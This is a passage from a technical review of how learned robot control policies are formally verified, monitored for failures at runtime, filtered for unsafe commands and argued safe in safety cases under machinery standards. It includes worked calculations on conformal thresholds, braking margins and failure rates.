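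### Colour images and attention layers

For colour images, the calculation with the GAN that Cai and colleagues had used did not fit in a GPU's memory. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a world model of 28,591 parameters, which is tiny compared with the video generators used to test robot policies. Its only latent is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. An engineer can therefore say which conditions a range of latents stands for, which isn't possible with a GAN, whose latents have no physical meaning. The proof lets the sun change height at every step, which is stricter than necessary, but it doesn't cover rain or a different vehicle ahead.

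The colour result is partial. Akinwande and colleagues settled just over 80 percent of the cells in 550 GPU-hours, and they had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. On the grey benchmark, the last fifth of the cells took most of the time. If the same happens here, they expect the full colour benchmark to take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

They also replaced the part of the controller that estimates the distance. The original version uses attention, which is hard to bound because it multiplies numbers that all depend on the image. To measure the cost, they gave three versions about ten GPU-hours each:

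| Distance estimator | Parameters | Cells proven safe | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 metres |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 metres |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 metres |

At the original size, each cell took nearly an hour. The original network is also more than twice as accurate, so choosing the network that is easiest to verify produces a car that judges distances less accurately. Cai and colleagues verified most of a 10-hertz version with attention, leaving 7.8 percent of the cells undecided, but the verification took about 3,600 hours.

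### How far this is from a VLA

The convolutional braking controller has about 220,000 parameters, based on a count of the weights in its layers. A VLA with three billion parameters has almost 14,000 times as many and uses attention throughout.

The number of cells is an even bigger problem. Dividing two quantities into 100 intervals each gives 10,000 cells. Six joint angles would give a trillion, even without the position of any object. Cai and colleagues warn that computing time could grow exponentially once a system has more than two state variables. Geng and colleagues avoid a fixed grid by splitting only the cells that need it. With about 13 minutes of computing for each system, they left 8 percent undecided on a cart and pole with four state variables, and 56 percent on a braking car with two extra quantities. Both proofs cover only the next 20 steps.

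π0.5 adds another difficulty, because it starts each action chunk from random noise. The noise for 50 actions of 18 numbers each would be 900 more inputs to bound, and the verifier would have to follow them through ten passes of the action expert.

The other requirements for a proof, a formal property and a motion model, are also missing. To treat "the soup is in the basket" as a reach property, someone would have to define it in terms of the can's position, and the motion model would have to predict whether the can slips between the fingers. For a large policy, it is more realistic to prove properties of a small safety filter that overrides unsafe actions.

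### The guarantee covers the surrogate

A proof that replaces the camera with a surrogate carries over to the real system only if the surrogate can produce every image the camera could deliver, because the proof doesn't cover the controller's behavior on missing images. Extra images that the camera would never deliver make the proof harder but don't invalidate it. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their surrogates to the camera, and their camera images come from a driving simulator.

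They do measure how similar the images are, on a score where 1 means identical. The colour world model reaches 0.823 on new frames from the simulator. The grey GAN reaches only 0.449, because it gets the average brightness about right but loses the structure of the scene. The one benchmark without undecided cells is therefore a proof about images that don't look much like the camera's. The comparison may be unfair to the GAN, since its training images aren't public and may have come from a different scene. In any case, an average score can't show that a model can generate every image the camera could produce.

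A more useful check would compare actions by testing, on a large sample of real images with known states, whether the controller's commands fall inside the range that the verifier computed for each state. If every command passes in a sample of 1,000 independent images, the true share of exceptions is below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This is statistical evidence about the conditions in the sample, so the combined argument is no longer a proof.

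The surrogate can also produce false alarms. A collision found with generated images may be caused by a flaw in those images, so an engineer should repeat the run with the real camera or the full simulator before attributing the collision to the controller.

A smaller gap is that Akinwande and colleagues don't claim that their bounds hold despite rounding errors in the software that computes them.

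### One image for each state

Geng and colleagues use a deterministic world model without latents. It generates only one image for each state, so the verifier does not have to bound variation among images of the same state. On four simulated tasks, the bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times as wide with a GAN surrogate as with this model.

Part of that gain comes from proving a weaker claim. Because each state has only one image, the proof doesn't cover differences in lighting or background. Geng and colleagues also say the model may struggle with cluttered scenes and large lighting changes. The approach suits a camera in a closed box with fixed lamps better than one on a car.

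They also train the surrogate so that the controller reacts to generated images as it does to real ones. On one task, this reduced the average error in the action from 0.248 to 0.018. The goal is sensible because the images affect the motion only through the controller's reaction. But the surrogate is then specific to one controller, so engineers who retrain the controller must also train a new surrogate.

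### Calculating the image from geometry

Estornell and colleagues compute bounds on the image without a learned surrogate. They divide a picture of the scene into objects, such as the two links of a swinging arm, and describe how each one shifts or turns when the state changes. For a first joint angle between 45 and 50 degrees, for example, the program computes linear bounds on every pixel of the first link. It does the same for the second link, then combines the two sets of bounds to cover the whole image.

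For scenes that follow this recipe, the bounds cover every possible image, which can't be guaranteed with a learned surrogate. The method handled colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, about ten times as many pixels as in the braking benchmark. Bounding one image took 4 to 26 seconds.

But the method works only for scenes that engineers can divide into known objects with known movements. This is possible for a simple simulated pendulum but hardly possible for a kitchen, where objects cast shadows on one another and cloth folds. The bounds were also useful only for several steps into the future.

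### Partly probabilistic guarantees

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, don't try to cover every starting state. They draw N starting states at random and, for each one, try to prove that the controller stays safe for K steps whatever the latents are. If the proof succeeds for V of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

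$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \;\ge\; \frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where the probability on the left is that of drawing a safe starting state. With 980 successes in 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.043, so at least 93.7 percent of starting states are safe. Narrowing that margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.8 million proofs. The method therefore avoids the explosion in the number of cells but can't establish very low failure rates. For the formula to hold, the starting states also have to be new ones that played no part in training.

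Ma and colleagues also use the bounds to train the controller. Their training objective penalises wide bounds on a safety score, such as the distance from the middle of a lane, and they train it more on starting states where the bounds are worst. This makes the controller easier to verify. They tested the approach on simulated aircraft landing and lane following, and on a small physical car.

Their theorem includes the real camera, which the other work on surrogates leaves out. They assume that every real image differs by at most ε from some image the generator can produce, and the verifier allows for that difference. But no finite set of photographs can confirm that the assumption holds for every image, and a large ε would make the bounds useless.

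### Distilling a policy into a checkable form

Another option is to replace the network with something simpler. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate a network that has learned a task by reinforcement learning. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, in this case about the state.

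The tree controls the system while the program records what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches. These records become new training data, so the tree also learns how to act after its own mistakes. VIPER gives a state more weight if a wrong action there costs more. If Q(s, a) is the reward the network expects after action a, the weight is

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Decision trees are easy to verify because a tree takes the same action in every state that gives the same answers to its tests. A solver can use the equations of motion to check each of these groups of states separately. Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree never loses a simplified game of Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart.

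In *MoËT* (2019), Vasić, Petrović and colleagues extended the idea to several trees, with a simple rule that selects which tree to use. The combined policy could behave in more complex ways than a single tree, and a solver could still check it.

The proof applies only to the tree, so the robot has to run the tree even if that reduces performance. These trees also test quantities such as the position of the ball. Testing the brightness of a single pixel would mean little, so a robot with a camera would need a separate network to estimate the positions first. That network would bring back the perception stage of a modular pipeline, and the proof wouldn't cover its errors.

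## Detecting failures while the robot runs

Nobody can yet prove that a large VLA will complete its task, so engineers also need to catch failures as they happen. A runtime monitor watches the policy as it runs and raises an alarm when a failure seems likely. A safety filter instead checks every command and overrides those that would break a stated safety condition, such as a minimum distance from a person.

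A monitor computes a signal that should rise when the policy is failing or likely to fail, compares it with a threshold, and triggers an action if the signal exceeds it. For the soup task, the signal might be how unusual the camera image is, and the action might be to stop the arm and call someone. Any of these three steps can fail. The signal may stay low while the can slips, the threshold may be too high, or the arm may stop too late.

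### What a monitor can watch

One option is to measure how much the current observation differs from those in successful runs. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, do this with two small networks that receive image features from the policy's own encoder. One network, g, has random weights that never change. The other, f, learns to reproduce g's outputs on successful runs. The score for an observation o is

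$$s(o) = \lVert f(o) - g(o) \rVert$$

The two outputs nearly match on familiar images, but the score is usually higher on unfamiliar ones because f was not trained to match g on them.

But a policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to close a box with two simulated robots, then changed the box's size and shape. The policy still succeeded in 41 percent of runs, but three monitors based on image similarity raised an alarm in every successful run.

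One monitor compares a policy's successive action plans. A policy might plan 16 actions, carry out eight and plan again, so the second half of the old plan covers the same moments as the first half of the new one. If the old plan moves a can to the left of a bowl and the new one moves it to the right, the policy may be about to hit the bowl. But two plans can also differ harmlessly, because each starts from random noise. The monitor therefore generates many plans at each step, compares the old and new sets statistically and adds up the differences over the run.

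Generating those plans takes time. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, measured 1.45 seconds per step with 256 plans, against about 0.04 seconds for a signal that uses only the observations. A policy can also fail while its plans are consistent, for example by steadily carrying the can to the wrong place. Where such failures dominated, the consistency signal caught only 44 percent of them.

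Römer and colleagues instead measure how scattered the plans are at a single moment. They divide the space around the gripper into cells and compute the entropy of the planned positions, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of plans in each cell. If half the plans go to a cell on the left and half to a cell on the right, the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the cells are. If the plans spread evenly over 16 cells, the entropy is 4 bits. A policy that has two good routes therefore scores lower than one with no clear plan.

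Like MIND's detector, *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to predict failure from the policy's activations, but it reads the VLA's last layer directly instead of using named features. Training needs both successful and failed runs, with one label for each run, and the detector adds less than a millisecond per step. On simulated tasks that it had not trained on, its average AUROC was 0.78, against 0.74 for the best alternative.

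A vision-language model can also judge the robot's progress. Agia and colleagues gave GPT-4o a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. In tests on a real robot that pushes a chair into place, the model caught nine of ten failures and raised no false alarms in ten successful runs. Given a single image instead of a video in the simulated box task, it classified every run as a failure. Its replies took 14 seconds on average, which is far too slow to stop a robot that is about to knock something over. Their system, Sentinel, therefore runs this check alongside the consistency signal and stops the robot if either raises an alarm.

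### Choosing the threshold by conformal calibration

Suppose engineers record 19 successful runs and note the highest score the signal reached in each. They want no more than 5 percent of new successful runs to cause a false alarm. Conformal calibration sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the kth one as the threshold, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

where n is the number of runs, δ is the target and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k is 20 × 0.95, or 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If that score is 8.4, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the signal goes above 8.4.

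If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 19, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. This is true for any signal, however well or poorly it detects failures.

With ten runs, k would be 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, rounded up to 11, but there is no eleventh score. Using the highest of the ten scores guarantees only a limit of 1 in 11, or 9.1 percent. Agia and colleagues aimed for 5 percent when they calibrated Sentinel's consistency signal for the chair task, but their ten successful runs were too few to guarantee that under this formula. Römer and colleagues also used ten runs for each real task and averaged their results over targets from 1 to 10 percent. By the same formula, ten runs can guarantee only the 10 percent target.

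Even with 19 runs, the 5 percent false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineers might have recorded. The rate for a particular set can be higher, and the chance that it exceeds 10 percent is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 percent.

The guarantee covers only successful runs. A monitor that raised an alarm at random in 5 percent of runs would also satisfy it, but would miss 95 percent of the failures. Engineers need to test a monitor on failed runs to find out how many failures it misses.

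The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false. Suppose a policy succeeds in 950 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor flags 5 percent of the successes and 90 percent of the failures. The monitor will raise about 48 false alarms and 45 correct ones, so about half of its alarms will be false.

A single threshold for the whole run can also delay the alarm, because normal scores often start low and rise later. FAIL-Detect, the system that Xu and colleagues built, uses a threshold that changes over time:

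$$\eta_t = \mu_t + h\,s_t$$

Here μ is the average score of some of the successful runs at time t, and s sets how the allowance above that average varies over the run. The remaining successful runs are used to choose h so that about 95 percent of them stay below the threshold throughout the run. When Xu and colleagues used this kind of threshold with the consistency signal, the average detection time on one simulated task fell to 119 steps, from 352 with a fixed threshold. A successful run took about 151 steps, so the fixed threshold typically raised the alarm long after a working policy would have finished.

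### What a moved camera does to the threshold

Suppose someone bumps the camera, leaving it 10 centimetres higher. If the new view adds 3 to every score, a successful run that would have peaked at 5.5 now reaches 8.5 and triggers an alarm. The new run is no longer equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the 5 percent limit no longer applies. A change that lowers the scores would cause fewer false alarms but more missed failures.

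How much this matters varies. Xu and colleagues simulated a 10-centimetre camera bump in the middle of a run and found that the old thresholds still worked well. On real robots, they changed the starting scene instead. One task was to fold a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and another was to wipe up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. In these tests, most of the signals became less accurate with the old thresholds, and some flagged nearly every success as a failure.

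Thresholds based on successful runs in the new setting worked better, but someone first has to notice the change and collect those runs. Xu and colleagues also point out that many successes in the changed scenes were slow or jerky, so perhaps some of them should have counted as failures.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) prepares a monitor like SAFE for such changes. It adds distracting objects to the scene or rewords the instruction, runs the policy again, and includes these runs in the monitor's training and calibration data. This should help to the extent that the changes in use resemble the ones in those runs, but it doesn't restore the guarantee for an arbitrary change.

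### How well the monitors work

| Monitor | Data required | Failures caught | False alarms | Time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, real chair task | 10 successes and a task description | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds after the start, on average |
| FAIL-Detect, best signal in each case | Successes only, about 17 to 30 per real task | Balanced accuracy about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots | Included in balanced accuracy | On average, before a successful run would end |
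| *SAFE*, new simulated tasks | Successes and failures; 30 of each for every real task | AUROC 0.78 | Depend on the threshold | Sometimes before a person would call the run a failure |
| FIPER, five tasks | 50 successes per simulated task, 10 per real one | 91% | 35% | After 30% of the maximum run length |
| SAFECAST, real robot with π0 | Successes and failures, including runs in altered scenes | F1 score 0.54 | Included in part in the F1 score | Not part of the main comparison |

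Sentinel's results look best, but they come from only 20 runs. Catching ten failures out of ten is compatible with an actual detection rate as low as 69 percent, and one false alarm in ten is compatible with an actual rate as high as 45 percent. The reported detection times probably leave out the wait for the vision-language model's reply. Used alone, the model took an average of 12.9 seconds to detect a failure on the chair task, but its replies took an average of 14 seconds.

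Balanced accuracy, which Xu and colleagues report, is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. A monitor that scores 76 percent could catch 90 percent of failures and raise false alarms on 38 percent of successful runs, or catch 57 percent of failures and raise false alarms on 5 percent. The figures in the table also use the most accurate signal in each case, and an engineer couldn't have known before the test which signal that would be.

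FIPER, a system by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the plans are scattered. Because it requires both signals, its false alarm rate stays within the limit that applies to each one alone. Sentinel needs only one of its checks to raise an alarm, so in the worst case the checks' false alarm rates add up. When Römer and colleagues let either signal alone trigger FIPER's alarm, using a fixed conformal threshold, it caught 93 percent of failures but also flagged 57 percent of successes.

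FIPER's best result, 91 percent of failures caught, uses a threshold that the conformal guarantee doesn't cover. With the two types of threshold that the guarantee does cover, FIPER caught 72 percent of failures with 16 percent false alarms, and 59 percent with 13 percent false alarms. Both false alarm rates are above the targets, which ranged from 1 to 10 percent. One likely reason is that most test runs had changed objects or positions, which the guarantee excludes. Römer and colleagues also used the same successful runs to train the observation signal and to set its threshold, though the proof requires separate runs.

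SAFECAST had a higher F1 score than SAFE in all four comparisons. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. On the real robot with π0, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But always raising an alarm would have scored 0.73, because about 58 percent of the runs failed and F1 doesn't count successful runs that correctly get no alarm. With π0-FAST, SAFECAST did slightly better than constant alarms (0.81 against 0.77). All these scores are averages over false alarm targets from 10 to 90 percent, most of which few users would accept.

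Rajaprakash and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.38 for SAFECAST with π0 on the real robot, compared with 0.26 for SAFE. They computed the area from a limited set of thresholds, using a method that gives constant alarms a score of 0 instead of the usual 0.5. A value below 0.5 therefore doesn't necessarily mean worse than guessing, as it normally would, and their figures can't be compared with the 0.78 that *SAFE* reports.

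Results can differ greatly even on the same data. Agia and colleagues report a balanced accuracy above 90 percent for their consistency signal on a task with a T-shaped block. Römer and colleagues tested that signal on rollouts from the same study, using different threshold settings and a different way of adding up the scores, and got 71 percent.

Alarm times are just as hard to compare, because papers report them in seconds, steps or fractions of a run. *SAFE* counts a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run, while Römer and colleagues leave missed failures out of the average. An operator needs to know how long after the alarm any damage would occur. *SAFE* comes closest to measuring this by comparing its alarms with the moments when people judged that a run had failed or needed help.

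Failed runs can also be easy to recognise simply because they last longer, as a robot that never finishes its task keeps going until time runs out. A score summed over the run will then end higher even if each step looks normal. Römer and colleagues conclude that this was the main reason summed scores identified failures in their tests, and that it made the alarms late. One version of SAFE also sums its scores, so run length may contribute to its AUROC. Comparing all runs after the same elapsed time would show how much.

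### Filtering unsafe commands

A safety filter doesn't need to know whether the robot is succeeding at its task. Suppose the gripper has to stay at least 10 centimetres from a fixed lamp. The filter lets a command through if the gripper could still stop in time after carrying it out for one control cycle:

$$d - v\,\Delta t - \frac{v^2}{2a} \;\ge\; d_{\min}$$

Here d is the distance to the lamp, v is the commanded speed towards it, Δt is the length of the cycle and a is the arm's maximum deceleration. The second term is the distance the gripper covers during the cycle, and the third is its braking distance.

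A gripper moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 1 centimetre in a 0.02-second cycle and needs another 5 centimetres to stop when braking at 2.5 m/s². The filter leaves the command unchanged at 30 centimetres from the lamp, and also at 16 centimetres, where the gripper could still stop 10 centimetres away. One cycle later, the gripper is 15 centimetres from the lamp. Even if it braked right after following the same command for another cycle, it would stop 9 centimetres away, so the filter lowers the speed to about 0.45 metres per second. A simpler rule that starts braking at 10 centimetres would stop the gripper only 5 centimetres from the lamp.

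For an arm with several joints, the filter looks for the command u closest to the policy's command u_π that still satisfies the condition:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that the robot can still stop in time}$$

This calculation needs no model of how the policy works. It uses a few measured quantities and a model of the arm's motion, so engineers can prove that it keeps the distance as long as the measurements and the motion model are correct.

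The filter must therefore measure the distance, the arm's speed and its braking ability correctly. If it overestimates the distance by 3 centimetres, the gripper may come within 7 centimetres of the lamp, so engineers should add the largest expected error to the minimum distance. A heavy load can weaken the arm's braking. If the sensor misses a glass vase, the filter won't protect the vase.

The filter needs a larger margin for moving obstacles. If a person's hand can approach at 1 metre per second, it covers 22 centimetres during the 0.02-second cycle and the 0.2 seconds the arm needs to brake, so the filter has to act at 38 centimetres instead of 16.

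The filter's sensors also matter. A filter that takes its image features from the policy's encoder may miss a hand because the policy's task never required detecting one. A separate depth sensor avoids this shared weakness but has its own faults.

Engineers should also test the policy with the filter switched on. The filter can slow or divert the arm, which can produce scenes that no demonstration contains. The policy may then keep driving the arm towards the lamp while the filter holds it back, so the arm stays safe but never finishes the task.

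### Filters in a learned latent space

A condition such as "don't spill the soup" is hard to write as a minimum distance. A filter can handle it with a world model that compresses the camera images into a latent state z (a list of numbers) and predicts the next latent state f(z, a) for each action a. Another network, trained on labelled images, computes a safety margin ℓ(z), which is positive while the soup is in the bowl and negative once it has spilled.

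The filter also has to know whether a spill is still avoidable. For this, it uses a value V that satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V\bigl(f(z,a)\bigr)\right\}$$

V is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it takes the best possible actions from now on. If V is negative, the soup has already spilled or will spill whatever the robot does.

Suppose the policy outputs a fast sideways swing of the bowl. The soup would still be in the bowl one step later, but V would be −0.2 because the soup would then spill whatever the robot did next. A slower swing gives a V of 0.3, so the filter chooses that instead. This is a more general form of the braking test, because the filter again checks whether the robot could still avoid the failure after the next action.

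Learned networks now replace the measured distance and the known equations of motion. The encoder has to capture how full the bowl is, the world model has to predict how the soup moves, and the margin network has to detect a spill. V is usually a learned approximation too. If any of these is wrong, the filter can allow an action that spills the soup.

Unfamiliar scenes are especially risky because the encoder may map an image of something new to a latent state that looks ordinary and safe. It therefore makes sense to monitor the filter's inputs for unfamiliar observations and switch to a more cautious action when they appear.

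### When stopping is dangerous

An arm bolted to a table can usually brake and hold its position, but stopping may be the wrong response if the arm is holding a pan over a lit stove. A robot that has to balance, such as a humanoid, falls over if its motors stop.

A rough calculation shows how little time there is. Treat the robot as a pole that pivots at the ground, with all its weight at a height l of 1 metre. Without any correction, a small tilt θ₀ grows as

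$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/l}\right)$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A tilt of 2 degrees grows to 20 degrees in about one second. A vision-language model that takes 14 seconds to reply can't prevent this fall, and neither can a person who first has to look up from other work.

To respond safely to a failure, such a robot should move into a stable position before switching off its motors. A separate balance controller could finish the current step, bring both feet to the ground, put down the load and crouch. This controller should rely on joint and motion sensors instead of the policy's cameras, so that a confusing image doesn't disable both the policy and the controller.

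The safety filter's condition also changes, from whether the robot can still stop to whether the balance controller can still bring it to a stable stance. Once the robot is leaning too far to catch itself with a step, it is too late to switch controllers, so the filter has to intervene before then, even if the policy might have recovered without help.

The right fallback also depends on the fault. A robot that has lost its cameras may still be able to crouch, but it can't safely walk to an empty part of the room. If its motion sensors fail, it may not be able to balance, and the best option may be to lower its body in a way that limits the damage.

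Engineers have to test the fallback from the states in which alarms occur, not only from a stable standing position. If the monitor catches 90 percent of failures in time and the fallback works in 80 percent of those cases, the system prevents 72 percent of failures. False alarms also trigger the fallback. If they occur in 35 percent of runs that would otherwise have succeeded, and the fallback is a crouch that causes a fall one time in 100, the monitor would add three or four falls per 1,000 such runs.

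## Combining the evidence into a safety case

Filters, monitors and fallbacks all lower the risk, but someone still has to decide whether the robot is safe enough to use. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. An outsider should be able to check every step of the argument.

### How the argument works

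A safety case starts with a hazard analysis. For each function of the robot, the writers ask how it could go wrong, in which situations, how badly it could hurt someone, how likely that is and whether people could still avoid the harm. They turn each serious hazard into a claim, then divide the claims into smaller ones until a piece of evidence can support each one directly. Many writers draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that links claims to evidence and to the conditions under which the claims hold.

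In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo, a VLA that drives a car and takes instructions from its user. They combined the system's functions, such as rejecting dangerous instructions, with nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing. They also included the claim that SimLingo accepts safe instructions, because a car that refused every instruction might never reach its destination.

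The safety case's top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. But one of its stated conditions is that SimLingo runs in the CARLA driving simulator, so the argument doesn't support driving on a real road.

### An arm that sorts parts near people

Suppose a factory wants a robot arm to sort sound and cracked ladder brackets into separate bins. An end-to-end policy controls the arm. The arm stands on a fixed base without a fence, and workers walk up to refill the tray. A laser scanner monitors the floor around the arm, and a separate safety controller stops the arm when someone comes too close.

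The top claim could be: "The arm is safe enough to sort these brackets in this cell, with trained adults nearby, using policy version 3 and the recorded safety settings." Using the arm for glass parts, or in a shop with children, would need a new case.

| Hazard | Claim | Evidence | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm hits a worker | The arm stops before a worker can reach it | Certified scanner and safety controller; measured stopping time | Someone leans in above the scanner's beam |
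| The gripper crushes a finger | The grip force stays below a safe limit | A limit in the gripper's hardware; force measurements | A sharp bracket can cut at low force |
| The arm drops or throws a bracket | No bracket reaches a worker | A speed limit and a shield; drop tests | The tests cover only these brackets |
| The arm restarts while someone clears a jam | The arm moves only after a manual reset | Tests of the safety controller | A colleague presses reset without looking |
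| A cracked bracket ends up in a ladder | Few cracked brackets reach the sound bin, and an inspection catches most of those | Sorting trials; tests of the inspection | The policy and the inspection may miss the same cracks |

For the first claim, suppose a worker approaches at 1.6 metres per second, and the scanner, controller and arm together need half a second to bring the arm to a stop. The worker covers 0.8 metres in that time, and an outstretched hand adds another 0.85 metres, so the stop has to begin by the time the worker is 1.65 metres from the area the arm can reach. The engineers measure the half second at the highest speed the safety controller allows, with the heaviest bracket in the gripper, so the calculation does not depend on the policy.

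The last claim depends on the policy. If it sorts all 300 cracked brackets in a test correctly, its true error rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. With 2,000 cracked brackets a year, up to about 20 could still end up in the sound bin. A second inspection that catches 95 percent of them would reduce that to about one, but only if its mistakes are independent of the policy's. If both rely on cameras, both may miss the same hairline crack, so an ultrasonic test would be a better second check.

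Perturbation tests also belong in this part of the case. If a new tray colour changes how the policy sorts, the 300 trials are weak evidence of how it will perform with the next delivery of trays. Findings about the policy's activations can suggest what else to test, but nobody can yet convert them into an error rate.

### Why failure-free hours are not enough

ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions from Performance Level (PL) a to PL e, the highest. PL d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect people, even if nobody is nearby.

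Suppose the developers wanted to remove the scanner because the policy had learned to avoid people. To show by testing alone that the policy meets the PL d limit, they would have to run it for a very long time. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For this chance to be at most 5 percent when λ is one per million hours,

$$T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-6}} \approx 3.0 \text{ million hours}$$

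That is about 340 years for one robot running day and night, or 3.4 years for a hundred robots. If one dangerous failure occurs during that time, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

Few teams would leave a policy unchanged for that long. If they retrain it every three months, a hundred robots collect about 219,000 hours with each version. Even if no failures occur, those hours show only that the failure rate is below about 14 per million hours. The hours also have to include people approaching the arm, because running it in an empty hall provides no evidence that it avoids people. Simulated hours count only as far as the simulator reproduces real failures.

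Conventional safety functions reach much lower rates without centuries of testing. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens example of an emergency stop. The part that detects the stop request has a calculated rate of 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, and the part that evaluates the request has a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹. Together, the two rates amount to about one dangerous failure in 170 million hours.

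Engineers calculate such rates from data on how often each component fails, how many faults the self-tests detect and whether a second component can take over. For example, suppose two switches can each cut the motor's power, and each fails dangerously once in 10 million hours. If a tenth of these failures affect both switches at once, which is the cautious assumption in the Siemens example, the pair fails about once in 100 million hours. Separate failures of both switches add little to this rate if the self-tests find the first failure quickly.

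This method doesn't work for a learned policy. No data sheet gives its failure rate, and it can make the same mistake every time a similar image appears. Running a second copy as a backup wouldn't help, because the copy would make the same mistake.

### Leaving the policy outside the safety function

Designers usually let the policy choose the movements and have a simpler, certified layer protect people. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers this use of a safety function without AI to protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The technical report also covers AI inside a safety function and AI as a tool for designing one.

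According to Ding and colleagues, the standards for industrial robots define four modes for working near people. In the first, the arm stops and stays still under supervision while someone is close. In the second, a person guides the arm by hand. In the third, the arm slows down or stops depending on how far away people are, as in the bracket example. In the fourth, the system limits the arm's power and force so that contact doesn't injure anyone.

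Products with such layers are already for sale. In a press release, Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that an arm that can move at up to 10 metres per second without a fence had been certified. Built-in sensors detect objects within the arm's range, and the arm adjusts its speed. The company states that all the arm's safety features reach PL d. That rating is evidence only about those features, so a customer's policy could still sort brackets into the wrong bin.

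*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) proposes a different division, because verifying a whole end-to-end policy is infeasible with current tools. A large module condenses the images and the instruction into a short list of numbers. A second module combines this list with simple measurements, such as distances from a laser sensor, and chooses the action. The idea is that a robot may need vision and language to decide which object to approach, but distance measurements can be enough to tell whether moving forward would cause a collision.

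Some developers put AI inside the safety function itself. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate written safety rules into conditions that a computer can check. Two processing channels then run in parallel. They describe their prototype as a path towards PL d, which is not a certification. Two channels protect against a broken circuit board, but if both use the same perception network, both could overlook the same person.

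NVIDIA sells components for building protective layers as Halos for Robotics, introduced in June 2026. According to NVIDIA, the computer includes a "safety island", a processor that is physically isolated from the main computer and has its own power supply, clocks and connections. NVIDIA calls it "SIL 3 capable", meaning suitable for safety functions at a level roughly equal to PL e. A robot maker would still have to show that its complete safety function reaches that level.

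Halos also includes a design in which AI analyses images from cameras around the workplace and adjusts the robot's behaviour. This makes the safety function depend on learned perception again, which brings back the problem of showing how often it fails to detect a person. NVIDIA offers the basic software in early access and says its robotics middleware is not yet for safety applications. It also helps write several of the relevant standards and has a commercial interest in what they require.

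A protective layer interrupts work when it stops the robot, and *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) notes that overly cautious stops can reduce efficiency. If workers pass the bracket arm 200 times a day and each pass stops it for ten seconds, the arm loses about 33 minutes a day. That could tempt someone to disable the scanner, so the safety case should include how often the arm stops.

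When a robot has to balance, its safety function includes part of its learned software. Ding and colleagues surrounded a Unitree G1 humanoid with certified types of equipment, including a light curtain, which detects anyone who breaks its beams. They could account for everything up to the safety controller sending the stop command. Cutting the power would make the robot fall, so it then depends on its own balancing policy to come to a balanced standstill. Nobody has a failure rate for the robot's part of the stop, so the complete safety function has no Performance Level.

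### Harms that the protective layer misses

A sensor that measures distance can't detect some harmful mistakes. A robot arm can move slowly, push gently and keep its distance from a person's body, and still tip hot soup into their lap. A hospital robot can obey every speed and force limit while handing a patient the wrong medicine.

The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of safety. Functional safety deals with faults such as a broken sensor, physical safety with collisions and contact forces, and behavioural safety with what an AI-controlled robot does, including following a harmful instruction. Most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) dealt with physical safety.

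The manufacturer is still responsible for some of the harms that the layer misses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires measures against the ejection of hot material and against a machine dropping what it holds. It also requires manufacturers to first eliminate hazards or minimise risks through the design, then add protective measures, and finally inform users about the remaining risks.

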